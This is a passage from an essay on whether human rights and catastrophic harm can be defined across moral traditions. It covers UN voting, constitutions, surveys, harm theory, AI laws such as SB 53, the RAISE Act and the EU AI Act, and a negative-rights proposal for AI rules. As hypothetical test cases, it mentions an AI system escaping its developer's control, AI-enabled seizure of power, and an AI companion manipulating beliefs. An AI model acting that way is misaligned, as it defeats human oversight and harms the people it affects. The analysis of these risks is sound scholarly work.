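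The Canadian legal philosopher Grégoire Webber objects to an earlier stage of the courts' reasoning. In *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009), he argues that courts begin by reading a right too broadly and then ask whether the state may override it. On that approach, a law against human sacrifice restricts religious freedom for a good reason, whereas Webber would say that religious freedom never included human sacrifice. He thinks that constitutions leave the scope of most rights open, and that legislatures should mainly be the ones to settle it. Once a legislature has properly settled a right's scope, nobody needs to balance the right against anything. Like Finnis, he doubts that goods have a common measure, so he thinks somebody has to choose between them, and he would prefer to leave that choice to people voters can remove.

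Webber leaves most of the ranking of goods to parliament, much as the margin of appreciation does, and faces a similar difficulty. The French parliament settled the scope of religious freedom almost unanimously, and Yaker still received a criminal conviction for wearing what she believed her religion required. Webber can answer that a legislature sometimes defines a right badly, but a court needs a standard to judge that definition. If the standard comes from the legislature itself, Yaker has no reason to go to court.

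## How much agreement there is

Evidence of a shared moral basis for human rights can concern the words people accept, how they rank what those words protect, or their verdicts in particular cases. Agreement on words is by far the easiest to find. Confucius and Xunzi, a later Confucian, both valued justice and loyalty to parents but ranked them differently. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi thought a son should follow what is right when it conflicts with his father's wishes. They would probably have given the thief's son different advice.

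### Agreement on words

Forty-eight states voted for the Universal Declaration in December 1948, and none voted against it. Eight abstained, and Honduras and Yemen did not vote. Six of the abstainers were communist states: the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Yugoslavia. Soviet delegates complained that the text threatened national sovereignty and failed to condemn fascism. South Africa, whose new government was beginning to introduce apartheid, argued that the Declaration went well beyond the rights everyone accepted. Saudi Arabia objected to the freedom to change one's religion and to equal rights in marriage.

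Only the Saudi objection was mainly about how people should live, and it did not divide Muslim countries from the rest. Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, Syria and Turkey all voted in favour, and Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, cited the Qur'an in defence of the freedom to change religion. But fewer than sixty governments took part in the vote, at a time when European empires still ruled much of the world. In 1993, 171 states reaffirmed the Declaration by consensus at a conference in Vienna. They called human rights universal but added that countries should bear national and regional differences in mind, so a government could agree to the text because of either statement.

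The treaties have even more support. The two Covenants have 175 and 173 parties, and every UN member except the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child. About 190 states have joined the 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW).

National constitutions also use much of the same language. Law and Versteeg (2011), in *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism*, coded 729 constitutions from 188 countries, covering 1946 to 2006. By 2006, freedom of religion, freedom of expression, private property and equality each appeared in 97 per cent of the constitutions in force. The share that mentioned women's rights had risen from 35 to 91 per cent. Of the 56 rights on their list, the average constitution contained 19 in 1946 and 33 in 2006.

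These figures probably overstate the agreement. Law and Versteeg did not code clauses that limit rights, except for property, because such clauses vary too much to compare. A constitution that protects free speech and one that protects it only within the limits of Shari'ah would therefore score the same. Many former British colonies also had little part in choosing the words, because Britain gave them a ready-made bill of rights at independence. Kapiszewski, Groen and Newman report that later research on the recent wave of constitutions found important differences in the principles behind similar texts.

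Ordinary people mostly accept the language of human rights too. In a poll of more than 36,000 people described in Open Society Foundations' *Barometer in Context* (2023), over 70 per cent said that human rights "reflect the values I believe in". According to the poll's main report, *Open Society Barometer*, average majorities of 85 to 95 per cent thought it wrong for governments to deny people rights on grounds such as religion or appearance. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported a similar result from an Ipsos poll, in which 73 per cent of 23,249 people in 28 countries believed that everyone is born with human rights.

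Both organisations campaign for human rights, so their presentation of the results should be treated with some caution. A more serious problem is that people can agree that human rights reflect their values without naming any right. One person may be thinking of fair trials and another of protecting her religion from insult. People may also like the idea of human rights but distrust those who invoke it, as Mutua does. In the Open Society poll, 42 per cent of respondents across thirty countries, and 76 per cent of those in Bangladesh, agreed that Western countries use human rights to punish developing ones, according to Western Standard's news report *Soros' society wants human rights protections against tech intrusion of minds*.

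Anthropologists have looked for agreement in societies that pollsters rarely reach. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They then coded 3,460 paragraphs from an archive of anthropologists' writings on 60 societies, which an earlier researcher had selected to represent all regions of the world.

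The paragraphs contained 962 moral judgements about these behaviours, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, some of whom admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk valued respect for property. Alfano, Cheong and Curry later extended the study in *Moral universals* (2024), using software that searched descriptions of another 196 societies for morally relevant words. They again found most of the seven values in most societies.

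A result of 961 out of 962 is less surprising given how the coders worked. They counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Two of the three coders also co-wrote the study, and at first they agreed poorly with the third about which paragraphs concerned dividing resources. There is little evidence for some values; fairness in dividing resources appeared in only nine of the 60 societies. Curry and colleagues reasonably answer that anthropologists had not set out to record these values and probably missed many examples. Their result still counts strongly against the claim that societies share no moral values.

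But the seven values are not human rights. Respect for property appeared in 54 societies, but they differed over who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. Loyalty to one's group and deference to superiors can conflict with human rights, which protect strangers and restrain rulers. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the study, noted that the list leaves out a rule against hitting people, which he suspected every society has. The reply to his comment says that people condemn harm only in some settings. It says they generally think it is wrong to attack a neighbour, right to punish an offender, and neither right nor wrong to do some kinds of harm in conflicts between groups. If that is what all societies share, it offers little protection to a prisoner or a captured enemy, whom human rights law protects from torture.

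### Agreement on ranking

Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly each society held the seven values or how it handled conflicts between them. They had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some put family before the wider group and others did the reverse, and a duty to take revenge sometimes gave way to keeping the peace within the group. The philosopher David Wong, who used the disagreement between Confucius and Xunzi in his comment on the study, doubted that any theory can identify a single correct answer to every serious conflict of this kind.

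Surveys of values show a similar pattern. In an appendix, Curry and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which students and teachers in 20 countries rated 56 values. Several values, including benevolence and conformity, were close to universal. But people in communal societies gave more weight to tradition and conformity, while people in societies based more on contracts gave more weight to directing one's own life. Griffin's account of human rights depends on autonomy, so it would fit the priorities of the more contract-based societies better.

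Even Western countries, which share a political heritage, rank rights differently. The World Economic Forum's *Which are the most important human rights?* (2016) describes a YouGov survey in which people in the United States and seven European countries chose up to ten rights from a list of thirty. The right to vote came first in five of the eight countries, but people's answers depended largely on where they lived. The survey does not show that anyone rejected the rights they left out, because they could choose no more than ten.

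Constitutions provide weaker evidence about how rights are ranked, since drafters can list as many as they like. But Law and Versteeg found that constitutions tend to be one of two types. *Libertarian* constitutions emphasise protection from the state, especially from arrest, torture and unfair trials. *Statist* constitutions give the government a larger role and more often include rights to work, education, food and health care. A constitution's position between these two types and the number of rights it contains explained 90 per cent of the variation in rights across the whole period studied. Constitutions within each group have become more alike over time, while the two groups have grown more different from each other.

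The division does not correspond neatly to two conceptions of the good. Luxembourg's constitution is in the same statist group as North Korea's because both promise work, rest for workers and free vocational training. The libertarian group consists mainly of countries with an English legal tradition, so a constitution's position may depend as much on who ruled the country as on what its people value. The two variables were also poor predictors of whether a constitution would establish an official religion or restrict abortion, which are two of the questions that people's thick accounts of the good influence most. Law and Versteeg saw no obvious common theme among the provisions their model failed to predict, and the main disagreement they found was about the role of the state.

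### Agreement on verdicts

CEDAW is an example of how governments can agree on a treaty's wording but still disagree about how to apply it. A government that joins a treaty can usually file a *reservation*, a statement that it does not accept part of the treaty. More than fifty states have attached reservations or declarations to CEDAW. Many of these concern only Article 29, which lets one state take another to the International Court of Justice over a dispute about the treaty, so they are not evidence of disagreement about the treatment of women.

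Other reservations concern Article 2, which requires states to abolish discriminatory laws, and Article 16, on equality in marriage and the family. Saudi Arabia declared that it need not observe any term of the treaty that contradicts Islamic law. Israel made a reservation on marriage so that its religious communities could keep their own laws, and India said it would not interfere in any community's personal affairs without that community's consent. The United Kingdom excluded the succession to its throne, which at the time favoured sons over daughters. All these governments had agreed that discrimination against women is wrong, but they did not agree that women must have an equal claim to a throne or an equal right to divorce.

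Reservations are also a sign that a government takes the treaty's wording seriously, since it would have little reason to exclude an article it expected to ignore. A state that joins without reservations may agree with the whole treaty or may not intend to apply it. Governments also change their minds, as Tunisia did in 2014 when it withdrew its specific reservations to CEDAW, including those on marriage and inheritance.

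Public support for human rights tends to fall when a question mentions a right's possible drawbacks. Ipsos' *Global attitudes to human rights* (2019) reports an online survey of about 17,000 people in 24 countries. Only 38 per cent said their country should never break international human rights law. Another 21 per cent would allow it in extreme circumstances, and 22 per cent thought the law should be just one factor in their country's decisions. The question did not distinguish absolute from qualified rights. Someone who would let the police delay a demonstration in a crisis, but would never let them torture anyone, might have chosen any of these answers.

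Support for asylum varies even more with the question asked. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes Towards Refugees 2026* (2026), 66 per cent of people across 29 countries agreed that those fleeing war or persecution should be able to find safety. The figure was 78 per cent in 2022, when Russia's invasion drove millions of Ukrainians abroad. But when Ipsos asked which response to a displacement crisis people preferred, 28 per cent chose humanitarian aid and only 6 per cent chose accepting refugees directly. People who prefer aid have not thereby rejected the right to asylum, though they may hope that refugees will exercise it in another country. UNHCR's *Public support for refugees remains stable after 75 years of Convention protection* (2026) reports that views also differ across countries and generations.

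The evidence of agreement is better for some simple imaginary cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Awad, Dsouza, Shariff and colleagues asked people about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In every country, more people approved of diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person than of pushing a man in front of it to stop it, though the level of approval varied a great deal between countries. The participants were volunteers on a website, and none had to act on their answer. Still, the result suggests that people in very different cultures see something especially wrong in using a person's body as a tool, an idea that Finnis and many human rights lawyers also rely on.

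### From ratification to endorsement

People can accept the same right and disagree about what it requires, so legal recognition is a less reliable sign of moral agreement than some writers take it to be. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes human rights as a basis for regulating AI and recommends starting with negative rights that already have wide consensus, such as the right to life and the protection of property. The wording of these rights does have wide support. Nearly every constitution protects property, and so do most of the societies that Curry and colleagues studied. But a landlord and his starving tenants can both accept a right to property and disagree completely about an eviction.

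A government's ratification of a treaty also does not show that it believes in what the treaty protects. It may ratify to please an ally, to qualify for aid or because its neighbours have done so. If it expects no enforcement, it has little to lose by ratifying. Law and Versteeg compared countries with similar levels of democracy and constitutions of a similar age, and found that those with worse human rights records promised more rights. So a long list of rights is poor evidence that a government values them. Even a sincere government may not represent its citizens' views, particularly if they did not elect it.

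A country's failure to ratify a human rights treaty is not good evidence that it rejects the rights the treaty protects. The United States has not joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but few Americans think that children have no rights. Some opponents of the convention object to international supervision or fear that joining would weaken parents' authority. Whether governments keep their treaty promises is a separate question, better judged by their conduct after ratification than by the number of countries that have joined.

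### From hard cases to no common core

Disagreement about cases can mislead in the opposite direction, because the cases that produce the longest judgments are unrepresentative of what people think about human rights. Easy cases seldom reach a court like the one in Strasbourg as disputes about principle, since governments accused of beating suspects usually deny it rather than defend it. A reader who sees judges disagree about veils, abortion and blasphemy may therefore wrongly conclude that people share no moral ground.

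People may also disagree about a case for reasons that have little to do with their basic values. The European Court of Human Rights and the UN Human Rights Committee reached opposite verdicts on the French veil ban after applying almost the same test. Two judges who both value free speech may disagree about whether a speech is likely to start a riot. In their comment on Curry and colleagues' study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which two people earned money together, but one did three times as much work. The harder worker thought it fairer to divide the money by effort, and the other preferred equal shares. Both accepted that the division should be fair, and self-interest seems to explain their disagreement better than culture does.

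None of this proves that a common core exists, because its defenders can explain away any apparent exception as a conflict between shared values. Curry and colleagues did this with the Chuuk, suggesting that respect for property had given way to admiration for dominance. They may be right, but Bloom asked what evidence would count against their theory. The same question applies to claims about human rights. One could say that a slaveholder values liberty but ranks his property above it, though that kind of agreement does not help the people he enslaves.

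A more useful test is to name some verdicts in advance and see who rejects them. There is broad agreement that officials may not secretly torture a suspect to make him confess, and even the Cairo Declaration supports this. Far fewer agree that an adult may leave her religion. Saudi Arabia opposed this in 1948, and some countries still punish people for leaving. On this evidence, there is probably a core of agreed verdicts, but it is considerably smaller than the list of rights that most governments have signed up to.

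## Whether massive harm can be defined without an account of the good

A legal order for advanced AI may need agreement only on which harms no country is allowed to risk, rather than on a whole list of human rights. That looks easier to reach, because people with opposed views of the good life can all see that a plague is a disaster. But courts can enforce a ban on massive harm only if someone defines the term, which means deciding what counts as a loss and how much loss is too much.

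### Harm as a setback to interests

The best-known definition comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that to harm someone is to invade one of her interests. She has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose depending on what happens to it. A baker has an interest in her bakery, so an arsonist who burns it down harms her. An earthquake that destroyed it would also harm her in the ordinary sense, but Feinberg thought that only human beings, alone or in organisations, can invade an interest, and that lawyers usually mean this kind of harm. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and destroyed the bakery, a lawyer who followed Feinberg would look for the negligent people behind it.

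In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg distinguished people's more ambitious aims from their "welfare interests", such as health, freedom from severe pain, a tolerable environment and enough money to live on. Like the things Gewirth thought every agent needs, these are useful to almost anyone, whatever else she wants. A drafter could therefore define massive harm as a serious setback to the welfare interests of a great many people, without considering their other aims.

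Critics reply that nobody can identify interests without some view of what is good for people. If interests are whatever people want, a woman whose upbringing has taught her not to want an education loses nothing when the government closes the girls' schools. If interests are what is good for people whether they want it or not, the drafter needs a list of goods, and a religious believer may ask why it includes money but not salvation. Feinberg admitted that his definition was strictly speaking circular, because a person probably has to know what an interest is before he can understand the definition.

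The harm principle holds that the state may restrict freedom only to prevent harm to others. Tahzib argues in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* that this principle is shorthand for a wider moral theory, and that the wider theory, rather than the principle itself, explains what rights people have. Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, lists what counts as harm among the contested questions whose answers human rights presuppose.

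The critics are right that "interest" is not a neutral word, but how much this matters depends on the harm. Almost everyone considers staying alive an interest. A drafter needs a contested theory of interests mainly when a harm affects something that some people do not consider an interest.

### Choosing a baseline

Calling something a setback also requires a baseline against which the victim is worse off. On the *counterfactual* account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. On the *historical* account, it harms her if it leaves her worse off than she was before. In *Harm*, Rabenberg cites Feinberg as an influential defender of the counterfactual account. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended the historical account in 1990 but had rejected it by 2011.

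Both accounts give odd results. If one poisoner kills a man minutes before another would have, the counterfactual account implies that the first hardly harmed him. It also implies that a rich uncle harms his nephew by deciding not to give him a car. The historical account avoids these results, but it has trouble explaining how slavery harms a child born into it, who was never better off. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) defends a version of the historical account on which an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off.

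De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that the counterfactual account fails in cases like the poisoner and the uncle because it cannot accommodate the unstated ideas about well-being that people use when they judge harm. If this is right, the account is not neutral between theories of well-being, though many philosophers like it because it seems to be. *Harm as negative prudential value*, where "prudential" means good or bad for the person concerned, offers an alternative that makes no comparison with a baseline and aims to avoid presupposing any substantive theory of well-being. Even if this definition succeeds, an official who applies it still has to decide which conditions are bad for people.

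The baseline matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a treaty delays an AI model and so delays the discovery of a cancer drug by five years. On the counterfactual account, the treaty harms every patient who dies waiting for the drug, perhaps millions. On the historical account, the cancer made them worse off and the treaty did not. Supporters and opponents of the treaty could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether it prevents massive harm or causes it.

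### Shklar on the worst evils

The political theorist Judith Shklar proposed to begin with what people fear. In a passage that Kaufmann quotes in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*, she called cruelty, and the fear it inspires, an evil "which all of us know and would avoid if only we could". Samantha Ashenden and Andreas Hess, in an essay that Bunk republished, describe this as a "negative universalism". People might agree on what they want to avoid without agreeing on a plan of life.

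Shklar saw an objection to this herself. In *Putting Cruelty First*, she observed that most people may agree about right and wrong but differ enormously in how they rank the vices. A believer who thinks of sin as an offence against God must rank pride as the worst vice, because it is a rejection of God. Someone who puts cruelty first judges by what people do to one another and has almost stopped thinking about sin. Putting cruelty first is therefore not neutral between religious and secular views.

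But a ban on cruelty may not require ranking it as the worst evil. A bishop who thinks pride is worse than cruelty can still sign a treaty against cruelty. He and Shklar would come into conflict only if preventing one evil meant permitting the other, for example if the police could stop a blasphemous play only by beating the actors.

The greater difficulty in applying Shklar's idea to AI is that she defined cruelty as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear, so a laboratory accident that kills a million people involves no cruelty. Her idea fits better where a government uses AI against its own population. Invernizzi (2026), in *Putting Public Cruelty First*, reads her as mainly concerned with the cruelty that becomes possible when institutions make some people much more powerful than others. Risse describes the basis of human rights practice more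 broadly still, as a shared insistence that certain forms of "domination and abuse" are intolerable. Domination can be painless, so agreeing to prohibit it takes more than a shared horror of pain.

### Laws that count and laws that describe

American state legislators have defined massive harm mostly with numerical thresholds. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft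 if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

In New York's original bill, published by the New York State Senate, "critical harm" began at 100 deaths or serious injuries. In the amended text of the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lawmakers adopted California's definition instead and excluded falls in share value from property damage. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

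California's figure had also changed from an earlier draft of SB 53, which set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. No theory of harm explains why 50 is right and 100 is wrong, but legislators have to pick a number if they want developers to know when the law applies.

The legislators also had to choose a baseline, and they seem to have used two. They ask whether a model *materially contributed* to the harm, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying a rival would have released a similar model the next day. But they also apply a counterfactual test, excluding information that people could have found in much the same form elsewhere, such as a recipe an attacker could have copied from a textbook.

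International criminal law mostly defines massive harm without specifying a number of victims. Under the *Genocide Convention* (1948), genocide consists of certain acts, including killing members of a group and forcibly moving its children to another group, with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The drafters set no minimum number of victims. Under the *Rome Statute* (1998), which created the International Criminal Court, crimes against humanity include murder, enslavement and torture when committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A murder becomes one of these international crimes when it is committed with that intent or as part of such an attack.

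European lawmakers used much broader language. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the European market. That impact can come from how widely the models spread, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security or to "the society as a whole". In the Act's recitals, or introductory statements, lawmakers recognised psychological and societal harm and stated that the ultimate aim of AI should be to increase human well-being. That aim openly appeals to the good, though not to any particular account of it.

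The *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) has a narrower basis. It defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals. A chemist can test for these effects without a view about the good life. But deciding which uses to permit required a value judgement. The convention permits police to use tear gas against rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare, although the gas affects the lungs in the same way in both cases.

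### Four test cases

The table shows how these definitions would probably apply to four imaginary disasters. The ten incidents are assumed to involve few other serious injuries and less than a billion dollars of damage each.

| Case | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Genocide | Crimes against humanity | EU systemic risk | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered epidemic | Yes, if a model helped make a weapon or escaped control | Only with intent to destroy a protected group | Only as part of an attack on civilians | Yes | No, if the agent is a virus |
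| Ten separate incidents with 40 deaths each | No single incident is large enough | Only with intent to destroy a protected group | Only as parts of one attack | Probably, if the cause can spread | Only if the weapon is a toxic chemical |
| Lasting loss of self-government, no deaths | No | No | Not by itself | Probably | No |
| Mass persuasion that changes values | No | No | No | Only if it counts as manipulation or otherwise damages society | No |

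The engineered epidemic is the easiest case, and disagreements about it mostly have nothing to do with the good. If terrorists design a virus with an AI model's help and kill 100,000 people, the harm far exceeds any threshold. If scientists make the same virus while working on a vaccine and it escapes, the victims lose just as much, but the scientists have not attacked anyone and may not have made a weapon. The EU AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice asks developers to consider both biological accidents and attacks. Whether a law should include accidents depends on whether it is meant to punish the guilty or to keep everyone safe.

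The ten smaller incidents kill 40 people each, or 400 in total, but none passes the American threshold of more than 50. One incident with 51 deaths would pass it. This looks arbitrary, because a victim's family has no reason to care whether the 360 people killed in the other incidents died on the same day. The legislators may have wanted to separate catastrophes from the accidents that any popular product eventually causes. Cars would quickly pass a threshold of 50 deaths if the deaths from every crash were added together. One very large incident can also overwhelm hospitals in a way that ten smaller ones do not.

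The gap is also smaller than it looks. A catastrophic risk concerns what might happen, and a developer whose model has already caused ten incidents with 40 deaths each can hardly call a larger one unforeseeable. Both states also require developers to report a loss of control that causes even one death or injury. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. It is less clear whether developers must report when the model never escaped control but ten different customers used its advice to poison people. Under the European code, a developer reports even a single death within ten days if its model directly or indirectly led to it. A pattern of small incidents can therefore emerge sooner than under the American thresholds, which put more weight on concentrated harm.

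The loss of self-government is a harder case. Suppose a small group uses AI to run the police, the courts and the news, and nobody can ever remove it from power, but it feeds everyone and kills no one. Under the American statutes, it has caused no catastrophe unless it also damages or steals a great deal of property. The Rome Statute treats domination as a crime in one form, apartheid, but only where one racial group systematically oppresses another. The EU definition probably covers the case because the group's rule affects fundamental rights and society. The European code mentions democratic processes and concentration of power among the examples developers should draw on, but neither is among the four risks that all developers must consider.

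Calling this a massive harm means treating self-government as very important even to people who are safe and well fed. Shue would reach that conclusion without ranking self-government as a separate good, because subjects who cannot remove their rulers have no guarantee that they will continue to have food. But a government that holds no elections will not sign a treaty that describes its own country as a catastrophe. A historical baseline, which condemns only the loss of self-government that a people already had, would make agreement easier but would be unfair to people who never had any. Democracies and dictatorships might both support a narrower rule against using AI to take over *another* country, since the two Covenants already recognise every people's right to self-determination and no ruler wants to lose power to a foreign AI.

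The last case comes closest to a direct dispute about the good. Imagine that half the people in a religious country talk every day to an AI companion, and after ten years most of them have lost their faith. They are content, and the change was an improvement by their current values but a disaster by their earlier ones. Feinberg's account does not settle which set of interests to use. He denied that making someone's character worse necessarily harms him, since he may have no interest in having a good one. A bishop would say that these people have lost the most important thing in their lives, even if they do not miss it.

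A drafter can avoid judging the new values by asking how people came to hold them. The European code defines "harmful manipulation" as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" on a large scale or among important decision-makers, and gives particular attention to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention the computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion of a right to mental security, including a right not to be lied to by AI systems (*Narrow Rules are not Enough*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). A bishop and an atheist could both support such a right because either could become a victim of manipulation.

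But if the companion told no lies and made no secret of its aims, by this test there would probably be no harm, and the bishop would still see a catastrophe. He could also ask why a missionary may try to convert people but a machine may not. An official could answer that the machine speaks to millions at once and has intimate information about each of them. That is a reason to treat it differently, but it assumes that people should form their beliefs without this kind of pressure. The law would then rely on a view of how people should come to their values, though not of which values they should have.

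### Adding up lives

Setting a threshold of 50 deaths means adding one person's death to another's. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek objected that nobody suffers the total, because each victim loses only her own life. He would therefore toss a coin to decide between saving one stranger and saving five. Few people agree with him, and regulators who did could hardly set priorities. But many people who think more deaths are worse still deny that the state may kill some people to save a larger number.

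In February 2006, the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the defence minister, as a last resort, to have the air force shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon. Parliament had passed the law after a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt's banking district in 2003 and threatened to crash into a tower. The Court ruled against it partly because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such a case. It also held that shooting down a plane with innocent passengers and crew aboard would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as objects in an operation to save others.

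The Court rejected the government side's argument that the passengers would probably die within minutes anyway, because human life has the same protection however long it is likely to last. It also rejected the argument that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane, calling this an unrealistic fiction. It doubted that a minister could know enough about events on board in the short time available. The Court saw no violation of dignity if only the hijackers were on the plane, because they would be answering for a danger they had created.

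The judges held that the state may not kill the 300 passengers to prevent 3,000 deaths, but they did not deny that 3,000 deaths are worse than 300. Their ruling is a kind of ranking that a utilitarian would reject, but it does not prevent anyone from defining massive harm by numbers. California's legislators use a number to decide when a company must assess and report a risk, which does not involve killing anyone. A treaty that allowed governments to bomb a data centre to stop an AI-designed epidemic would be different, because any cleaners working inside would be in the same position as the passengers.

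Some lawyers had argued that citizens must sacrifice their lives if nothing else can save the state and its legal order from destruction. The Court did not decide whether this duty exists, because the aircraft law concerned smaller attacks. Its judgment is therefore a clear precedent for a hijacked airliner but not for disasters that threaten everyone.

### Extinction and people who never exist

Catriona McKinnon, a British political theorist, has proposed an international crime of "postericide" for threats of that kind. In *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017), she defines it as intentional or reckless systematic conduct that is fit to bring about near human extinction. She has applied the idea mainly to climate change, but it could also cover a company that knowingly built an AI system capable of killing nearly everyone.

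Postericide differs from genocide in two useful ways. The offender only has to know about the danger and go ahead, even if she doesn't want anyone to die. A prosecutor can also act before the disaster, which is sensible because no court would exist after an extinction. It is harder to decide what conduct is "fit" to cause extinction. Scientists can estimate the effects of a nuclear war fairly well, but experts disagree widely about whether any AI system could do so. That disagreement is mostly about facts and probabilities, so a better theory of the good would not end it.

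The explanation of why extinction is so bad does depend on a theory of the good. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only extinction would prevent all the future generations that might otherwise live.

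On Feinberg's account, people who never exist have no interests and so cannot be harmed. Killing everyone would still harm about eight billion living people, which is more than enough to justify a ban. The living also have interests in what happens after their deaths. Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that many projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose much of their point if people knew that humanity would soon end. A definition based on interests can therefore partly explain why extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over a longer history.

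Suppose, however, that everyone freely decides to have no children, perhaps because they prefer the company of machines. Nobody dies early or suffers a setback she has not chosen, so under a law that counts such losses, this is not a harm. Someone who thinks that the happiness of future people counts in full might consider it the worst thing that ever happened. The South African philosopher David Benatar would welcome it, since he argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. A Catholic might object that humanity had turned away from a gift of God. No account of harm would be neutral between these views.

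The crime McKinnon proposes does not depend on resolving this, because it concerns people who endanger others, not people who decline to have children. Even Benatar can oppose killing living people. It also helps that McKinnon includes *near* extinction, which would leave survivors whose children's lives could go badly.

The disagreement arises again when governments decide how much freedom to give up for a small reduction in the risk. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. If the future could otherwise contain a hundred trillion people, and each life that never happens counts as much as a death, the same chance adds another 100 million. Someone who counts only the living would treat this risk as comparable to a serious industrial disaster, while someone who also counts future people could justify very severe limits on research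 to remove it.

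## Human rights as the basis of binding rules for advanced AI

Governments that disagree about how much to value the future might still agree that AI systems must respect rights their own laws already recognise. Lawmakers could then take their list of forbidden outcomes from existing treaties and constitutions without agreeing on a theory of harm.

### From a possible consensus to a draft system

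In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asked whose values powerful AI systems should follow. He argued that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it, so building it into AI would impose one group's values on the rest. He looked for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. One of his three suggestions was human rights, on which there might be a global overlapping consensus. The other two were to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society, and to combine everyone's views by something like a vote.

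He wanted global principles because societies accept some oppressive practices, and because groups with decent but different moralities often clash. He also thought that AI, like the internet, might carry the same design choices across borders whatever national governments did.

Gabriel was cautious about the suggestion. Human rights doctrine mainly concerns what states owe individuals, so it gives little direct guidance about machines. Negative rights have wide support but only rule out certain actions, while positive rights, such as the right to education, would give designers goals to pursue but have less support. He also considered the ethical codes for AI that companies and public bodies had published. A survey of 84 codes had found agreement on words such as "fairness" and "privacy" but large differences over what they required, and few of the codes came from Africa, South and Central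 America or Central Asia. He concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus about AI "may be premature".

Bajgar and Horenovsky, an AI researcher at Oxford and a legal scholar in Prague, turned the suggestion into a design for binding rules. They separate an AI system's goal from the limits on how it may pursue that goal. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot sets the goal of a clean house, and the law only forbids the robot from achieving it by injuring the residents or locking them out. Negative rights suit this purpose because they forbid others from doing certain things.

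States would negotiate a convention listing the protected rights, which Bajgar and Horenovsky expect to include the rights to life, security of the person and property, and the right not to be tortured. National courts would hear most cases against developers and operators, and a specialised international agency could assess risks and settle disputes between states. In their Verfassungsblog article, they add that producers should be liable when an AI system violates a listed right, even if no more specific rule covers what it did.

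The convention would be too abstract to apply by itself, so the proposal counts an AI system's conduct, real or hypothetical, as compliant with human rights if a designated system of adjudication would judge it so. This approach comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described law as a prediction of what courts will do. Developers would train AI systems to make that prediction before acting. A delivery robot considering a short cut through a crowd would estimate how likely it was to hurt someone and how a court would regard that, and would drop the plan if the risk was too high.

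Bajgar and Horenovsky also suggest a way to build this into *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. If *R* is the most the system can earn from its task, and *p* is the minimum probability with which it should respect a right, they set the penalty for a violation at *R* ÷ *p*. This looks like a mistake. A plan that earns *R* and has a probability *q* of violating the right is worth *R* minus *q* times the penalty, so under their formula the system gains from the plan whenever *q* is less than *p*. With *p* at 99 per cent, it would gain from a plan that was 98 per cent likely to violate the right. The penalty should be *R* ÷ (1 − *p*), which in this case is a hundred times *R*.

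The mistake is easy to correct. The proposal would also block any plan above a fixed level of risk, but somebody has to choose that level. The paper notes that Americans tolerate about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 vehicles, and expresses the hope that AI systems can do much better. Someone who thinks cheap transport is worth some deaths would choose a different level from someone who does not, and neither could find the answer in the text of the convention.

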